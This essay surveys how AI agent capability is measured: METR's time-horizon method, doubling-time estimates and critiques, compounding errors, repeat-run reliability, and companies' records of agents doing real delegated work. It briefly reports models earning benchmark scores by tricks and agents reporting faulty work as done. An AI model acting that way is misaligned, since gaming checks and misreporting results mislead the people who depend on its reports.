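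Kwa and colleagues also read failed runs to see what had improved. They compared 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Twelve of GPT-4's failures involved repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, its most common fault. Its failures were on harder tasks, since it had solved many of those that GPT-4 had failed.

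### Why the January 2026 suite ran out of long tasks

A horizon is well measured only if the suite contains enough tasks shorter than it and enough longer than it. When a model solves nearly every task, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move that point by many hours.

The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The January suite had 31, which helped at first by lowering the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and had to estimate the times for the rest.

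Opus 4.6 arrived a few days later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, called the suite nearly saturated and advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The estimate's interval extends to 66 hours, more than five times the estimate itself. Cotra reports that of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. The five it never solved are a weak basis for locating the task length at which it starts to fail more often than not.

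In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tests could still show that Mythos was above a certain level but could hardly have distinguished a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. METR published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November. The full title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

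*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week would be a little over three times the estimate for Opus 4.6, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt a task, so one 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and failed attempts would yield no completion time. The 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original study would cover about 16 such tasks. Measurements in this range will therefore have to rely heavily on estimated times, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two for unfamiliar projects.

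### How fast the horizon doubles

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and on the tasks. The last column converts each into growth per year.

| Source | Models released | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1* | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
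| *Time Horizon 1.1* | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | to 2026 | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) | 10 times |

The well-known figure of about seven months comes from the original chart. The figure of about four months comes from the later suite and leaves out models from before 2023. News reports sometimes confuse the two. Newsroom America, for example, gives four months as the original chart's finding.

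The long-run doubling time of seven months lies well outside the interval of the November update, so the horizon has almost certainly grown faster in recent years than it did on average from 2019. It is much less clear whether growth is still accelerating, because the figures of 131 days (4.3 months) and 89 days both lie inside the new interval. The interval also covers a wide range of growth rates, from about five times a year (a doubling time of 4.9 months) to about 50 times a year (2.1 months).

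The choice of tasks affects these figures too. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the January suite. METR added the new tasks without a rigid selection rule, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, doesn't treat the two releases as independent replications because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

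In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, every 204 days compared with every 207. The faster growth therefore doesn't come only from models occasionally succeeding on long tasks while staying unreliable on short ones.

### Other kinds of work

In 2025 METR applied its method to other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A figure such as "12 hours" therefore means little without the qualifier "on METR's software tasks".

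Agents seem to have shorter horizons on computer use than on software tasks. In 2024 the best agent completed only 12.2% of OSWorld's two-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon there must have been below two minutes, while GPT-4 already had a horizon of three or four minutes on software. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed at most 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, so their horizon on that benchmark was presumably shorter than 45 minutes. The older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, at least 16 times as long.

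Part of that gap comes from scoring. OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, while METR's tasks often have a single required result. But scoring can't explain the whole gap, because OSWorld 2.0 also tests how agents handle interruptions and missing information, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. Kwa and colleagues found the same weakness in METR's tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length.

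For some work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. In METR's study of other domains, human time correlated only weakly with success on questions about videos. A person may have to watch an hour of film to answer a question that is easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites later work that also found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. It is still possible to fit a curve to such tasks and report a horizon, but two models with very different horizons might succeed on nearly the same tasks.

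### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption behind METR's curve with results from 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In their notation, for model j,

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − β × log₂ t

where αⱼ is the model's ability and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. They replaced the last term with β × f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls, and let the data determine its shape. All the models share the same f, because it describes the tasks.

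The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but takes a much larger improvement.

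To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

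The finding casts doubt on how much models improved while their horizons passed through the flat region, roughly from GPT-4 in 2023 to some point before Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and the recent part of it doesn't depend on the flat region. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, and both are well above 30 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but the result is close to the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update.

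Gregory Lewis objects more generally, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius are for heat. A doubling of the horizon every few months therefore doesn't show that capability is growing exponentially, since the same models could improve in a straight line on another reasonable scale. The objection is right, but it matters less to someone who wants to know which tasks an agent can do, because task length is what they want to measure.

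The logistic curve is also only a convenient description. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. This exponential curve is related to the constant failure rate in the next section. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons. The study concludes that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark and isn't a fixed property of the model, because it depends on the tasks and on the people whose times are used for comparison.

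Repeated runs show another limit of the curve. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the curve predicts, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did in 83%. Much of what decides success is therefore specific to the task and the model, and human time doesn't capture it. GPT-5, for example, always solved some tasks and never solved others.

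### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time each task takes a person as exact, although it often comes from a few people. In the January suite, 29% of the tasks had no usable measurements, so METR used an expert's estimate. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more, and METR left the failed attempts out of its averages. If those who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the averages are too low.

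A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much these problems matter.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Assume that all times are off by as much as people typically differ | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |

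In the last case, a horizon measured at two hours could really be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4 hours 36 minutes. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which the public data can't rule out, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If the people who attempted the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the shortest, the ratings of the long tasks would be too low by half. The horizons of the newest models would be too low by the same amount, so true growth would be faster than the chart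 shows. The effect on the long-run trend would be small, because the horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, and a 14th doubling would shorten the average doubling time by only about 7%. The same error would matter much more over a single year with three or four doublings.

METR says its times are probably longer than professionals would need for similar work in their own jobs, because the people it hires lack context. The failed attempts bias the times in the opposite direction. A published horizon of a few hours is therefore best read as hours rather than minutes or days, but the doubling time is accurate enough to distinguish four months from seven.

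### Whether developers train for tasks like these

A more serious doubt is that the horizon will rise faster than models' ability to do other work if developers train them on many tasks like those in METR's original suite. A program can check all of those tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind.

There is good evidence that progress has been uneven in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that developers have openly focused on. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models no outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

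METR's staff look for runs in which a model earned its score by a trick, and rescore them. METR also keeps part of its task suite private and runs open models only through companies that store none of the data it sends them. These two measures make it less likely that a model has seen the tasks, but no outside tester can prevent a developer from training on thousands of similar ones.

Kwa and colleagues partly answer this. Agents did worse on the messier half of the study's longer tasks, but they improved on it about as fast as on the other half, with no sign of a plateau. If training had helped only with clean, checkable exercises, the gap between the two halves should have widened. METR also found similar growth in other domains, which supports the same conclusion. But even the messier tasks in this comparison had automatic scoring, and the data end in early 2025, before much of the recent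 growth in training environments. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. The November update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models still do worse than people.

A time horizon can still be accurate for the kind of task a model was trained on. A model that learned to debug software by practising on thousands of bugs can debug software, which is useful to a company that needs this done. But it is a mistake to apply the same horizon to work that developers can't turn into training tasks as easily.

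## How errors add up over many steps

The time horizon describes how an agent's success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks have more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

### The basic calculation

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, then it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent with p = 0.99 completes 74% of tasks with 30 steps, about the length of a task in the first OSWorld. At 318 steps, the average in OSWorld 2.0, it completes 4%. It would need a p of about 0.998 to complete half of the tasks of that length.

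Turning the formula around gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | 30 steps | 318 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | nearly 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 94% | 53% | 346 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that task length can grow exponentially even while gains on short tests slow.

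### A constant failure rate

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, with length in human working time instead of steps. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the work would take a person. Its success rate then halves with each added half-life, as radioactivity does:

success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

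The half-life h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is the t for which 0.5^(t/h) = 0.8. Taking logarithms gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 0.0145h, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

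Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, instead of three times, which also suggests that agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate implies. This is a weak test because both figures come from one curve with only two parameters, so they aren't fully independent, as one of METR's researchers explains in a 2026 note on the limits of time horizons (METR doesn't fit the top of the curve separately).

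Ord also calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the lag would be roughly two years.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change:

success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

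The scale λ sets how long the tasks can be, and the shape κ describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. If κ is below 1, most failures come early, and an agent that gets through the start will probably finish. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate because of this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

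The change matters most for short tasks. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Required success | Constant rate | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 95% | 44 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 31 seconds |

The 99% row is close to guesswork. METR's logistic curve and Hamilton's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

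*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a κ below 1. Such a κ therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for a hard one. It completes about 60% of one-hour tasks and 51% of two-hour tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, with the same one-hour success rate, it would complete only 35% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks within the first hour.

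The same study found that a step can become harder when it is part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to apply a list of arithmetic rules, each to the result of the one before. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. When the model received the correct value at step 24 and did the second half as a separate task, its error rate fell back to about the level of the short task. Arithmetic in a prompt is not agent work, but the result suggests that a value of p measured on short tasks may not hold for long ones.

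### Repairing mistakes

Agents can also do better than pⁿ, because not every error ruins the task. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs four out of five of those mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.2%, which raises its success rate over 318 steps from 4% to 53%.

Agents are good at recovering from errors when the error is visible. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by returning an error or timing out. Most of the 15 models they tested did nearly as well as they had without the failures. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many of the models more than the tool failures did.

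A failed tool call usually returns a message the agent can act on, as in the train errand, where the error listed the right file name. If the agent had instead saved the 14:03 train, the next observation would have shown no sign of the mistake. High scores on recovering from tool failures are therefore weak evidence about r for misread numbers or forgotten requirements.

### Errors that lead to more errors

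An uncorrected mistake stays in the agent's history, where it can affect later steps. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, whereas pⁿ assumes it stays constant.

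Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To test each effect, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors still made them less accurate. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may well follow a series of wrong answers with another.

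Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were wrong or correct, because they worked out each turn afresh without referring back to those answers. For the other models, deleting old turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy per step that pⁿ implies.

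| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first model is less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than the last, but it can do a task 18 times as long. These models are from 2025, and the test, adding up numbers, leaves out most of what goes wrong in a browser. However, Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors caused later ones on ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA, so that effect isn't limited to their addition task.

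### Succeeding every time

The basic calculation also assumes that a second attempt is a fresh throw of the dice. To measure how far that is true, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success.) If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

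pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes, so the task's pass^4 score is 21%.

The tasks in τ-bench are customer-service requests to a shop or an airline. In one, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop's rules may not allow both a return and an exchange. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a written policy. Afterwards a program compares the company's database with the one correct outcome and checks whether the agent's replies include any figures the customer asked for.

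Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of these tasks on the first attempt. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a harder set of 97 banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules and some of its tools in 698 internal documents. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from about 19 documents. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, since the best model completed just 40% of the tasks even when it received them at the start.

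The table includes the results that Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reported for the banking tasks in May 2026. The last column shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard and every attempt independent.

| Model and tasks | One attempt | All attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop (2024) | 61% | 25% (of 8) | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (of 4) | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (of 4) | 2% |

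Agents repeat their successes far more often than they would if each attempt were independent, as they also did on METR's tasks, but they are still far from dependable. Once GPT-5.5 has completed a banking task, the chance that its next three attempts at that task all succeed is about 55% (20.6 / 37.4). For GPT-5.2 it was 36%. Part of that gain may come from the wider choice of search tools in the later test. GPT-5.5 also needed 9 searches per task instead of 19, and fewer steps mean fewer chances for error.

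Rabanser and colleagues are less optimistic about the trend. They ran each task five times, on GAIA and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them. Over two years of new models, accuracy rose a lot, but their combined measure of reliability rose only slightly. This is partly because the measure includes coping with tool failures, where most models already scored near the maximum. But consistency between runs was also low, and it didn't always rise with accuracy. On a scale where 1 means that every task always has the same result, whether success or failure, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 80.8% accuracy at 0.65 and another with 32.1% accuracy at 0.69.

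### What this means for short tasks

A 50% horizon is of little use to someone who wants to delegate a ten-minute errand without checking on it. Even with a 95% success rate, an agent given 20 errands a week will fail at one of them on average. For an errand of 30 steps, a 95% success rate requires an effective accuracy of 99.8% per step, and a 99% success rate requires 99.97%. According to METR's note, tasks where failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to check are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

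It is hard to establish whether an agent reaches such a level. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so it takes roughly 300 perfect runs to be fairly confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. For a 95% success rate, about 60 are enough. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

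A user with one recurring errand can estimate an agent's reliability more easily than METR can, because only that errand matters. Trying the errand 60 times gives better evidence than any published time horizon. Agents scored 98% on the short office tasks described earlier, well above what a general curve would suggest for unfamiliar work.

### What checks and retries can repair

Retrying helps when an agent fails by chance, but not when it can't do the task. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, one attempt succeeds on 50% of all the tasks, and three attempts succeed at least once on 62.5%. More attempts can't raise this above 67%. If it instead had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, three attempts would succeed at least once on 87.5%. Three attempts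 raised the success rate of Yang and colleagues' desktop agent from 66.4% to 76.4%, but it would have reached 96% if the attempts had been independent in this way.

Someone also has to identify which attempt succeeded. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time, and Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from it. The agent's own report can't replace a check, because agents on the office tasks often reported faulty work as done. Its stated confidence is only slightly more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average confidence had moved closer to their real success rate, but on GAIA it had not become a better guide to which answers were wrong.

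Checks are most valuable during a task, rather than only at the end. If a user checks only the finished work and restarts after each failure, the agent with 99% accuracy per step needs about 24 attempts at the 318-step task, or some 7,800 steps. If the user divides the task into ten equal parts and checks each one before starting the next, each part succeeds 73% of the time, and the whole task takes about 440 steps. These figures assume that checks catch every error and that errors don't recur, so real savings will be smaller. The user must also be able to tell whether a part is right, which is easy for a list of receipts but hard for the outline of a report.

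If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a check catches 80% of its failures, about 2% of the work that passes the check is wrong. That may be good enough for a draft. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but can't replace that person. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a check after the payment can't prevent. Such actions need a check beforehand, which is why Operator asked users to confirm an order before placing it.

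## How agents do on work that people really delegate

The tests described so far use tasks chosen because they are complete, repeatable and possible to grade, while people who delegate real work choose tasks for other reasons. AI companies have recently begun to publish records of how their agents handle such work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, much less than METR's time horizons would suggest.

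### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI has published two reports on how its research staff use coding agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains the method. An AI agent reads the record of each task and classifies the task as a success or a failure. OpenAI measures a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would need to do it. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

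OpenAI published the second report, with the same main title, on 18 November. It used an updated method, so its figures don't continue the earlier series. The table shows how often agents succeeded without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
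| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the human times are estimates. Language-model judges make mistakes, as the web benchmarks showed, and nobody timed a person on these tasks. Leaving out unclear outcomes may also raise the success rate, since a researcher who quietly gives up on an agent's attempt may leave no clear record of failure.

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

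OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may not come entirely from improved skill. If researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no change in the agents. The September report does list monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January, but it also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. The net effect could go either way, but a doubling in seven months is probably too large to come from the choice of tasks alone.

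According to the September report, a researcher intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. The success rate with help was therefore more than twice the rate without it. Some interventions may have corrected a mistake, while in others the researcher may just have added a detail or had a new idea.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is an important part of that definition, given the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours.

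### Why people delegate tasks that often fail

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, delegating it saves the researcher an average of 83 minutes of work, so it is worth doing if writing the brief and checking the result take less time than that. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the limit is 126 minutes. This calculation leaves out computing costs and assumes that the check catches every failure.

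OpenAI's researchers evidently find it worthwhile to delegate work to agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice to 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

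The same researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". Running an agent takes OpenAI's staff little time, so they can use agents heavily even if they throw away a lot of the output. Heavy use is therefore good evidence that agents are useful to people who can check their work, but poor evidence of how often they succeed.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI points out that this share is not comparable with OpenAI's success rate. An agent could lead a quarter of the work and still fail often.

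### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into a rough time horizon. The calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups took 2.8 and 5.7 hours each, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
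| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's own tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. These estimates are crude, because each curve is based on only two numbers and the 80% horizon is far shorter than any task used to draw the curve. Still, they suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks but are still unreliable at short ones.

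The writer Naam (2026) built an argument on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared the internal records of OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart, all at 80% success. For Google, Naam used the Gemini 4 Argon model card, the company's own description of the model and its test results.

| Estimate | Compared with OpenAI's horizon | Compared with Google's horizon |
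|---|---|---|
| Best model on 1 September, 26.7 hours | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| Same models as in the companies' records | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the first two ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the rough calculation above. Google's figure makes it less likely that the short horizon is peculiar to OpenAI's work, because Google has different models and staff.

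Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Naam credits METR with working to improve its tests and doesn't accuse it of hiding any of this.

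### How much of the gap is real

The ratio of 133 overstates the disagreement because it compares OpenAI's agents with the best model available from any company. Matching the models cuts the ratio to 33, so roughly a factor of four comes from the mismatch in models rather than from the difference between tests and real work.

The long horizons in this comparison are also forecasters' predictions from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. METR had warned that its tests became unreliable above 16 hours. Naam answers the objection that this index may not be the right measure.

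The choice of 80% also widens the gap. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is reportedly about a working week, or 40 hours, which is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated above for OpenAI's internal tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the 80% horizons for real work fall within this range. If real work is similar, an agent's horizon could be half an hour if it succeeds on slightly more than 80% of such tasks, but two minutes if it succeeds on slightly fewer. A horizon of 9 or 12 minutes then shows little more than that agents fail at about one short task in five.

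A larger correction accounts for how familiar people are with the task. METR's times come from people new to the task, and on METR's own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, the two scales differ by a similar factor, and correcting for it shrinks the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. This is the best single explanation of the gap, but it depends on that assumption and on a handful of tasks at METR. ErnestScribbler found that other errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is far too little to close a 33-fold gap.

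Critics of Naam's argument also point to impossible tasks. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to make an idea work that can't work. If such requests make up more than a fifth of the total, even a perfect agent would fall short of 80%. Repeating the calculation for October shows how much this could matter:

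| Share of impossible tasks (assumed) | 80% horizon on the other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of nearly three. They could also explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly, since even better agents can't complete them.

The two sets of tasks also differ in kind, since OpenAI's researchers delegate tasks ranging from watching a training run to writing code for the company's servers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on these tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. METR found that models' scores on its costlier tasks are closer to OpenAI's figures, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the original suite and not only from how OpenAI keeps its records.

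Together these corrections could account for most of the 33-fold ratio, but the long horizons are still a poor guide to practical use. People who delegate work to an agent already know the job, and some of their requests will be vague or impossible, so a horizon of minutes at 80% success is more relevant to them. Naam is therefore right that the extrapolated horizons mislead people about real work. But saying that METR's chart is wrong goes too far, because the chart measures success on a different kind of task and against a different person's time.

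### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

OpenAI's records cover many tasks but contain little information about the quality of each result. Epoch AI graded a small number of its own tasks by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The agents attempt tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and have to gather the context themselves. A rubric lists what Epoch AI would expect of an employee, and a score of 100% means that it could safely hand the task to an agent.

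In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider the task failed, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every result. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so a 65% score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work.

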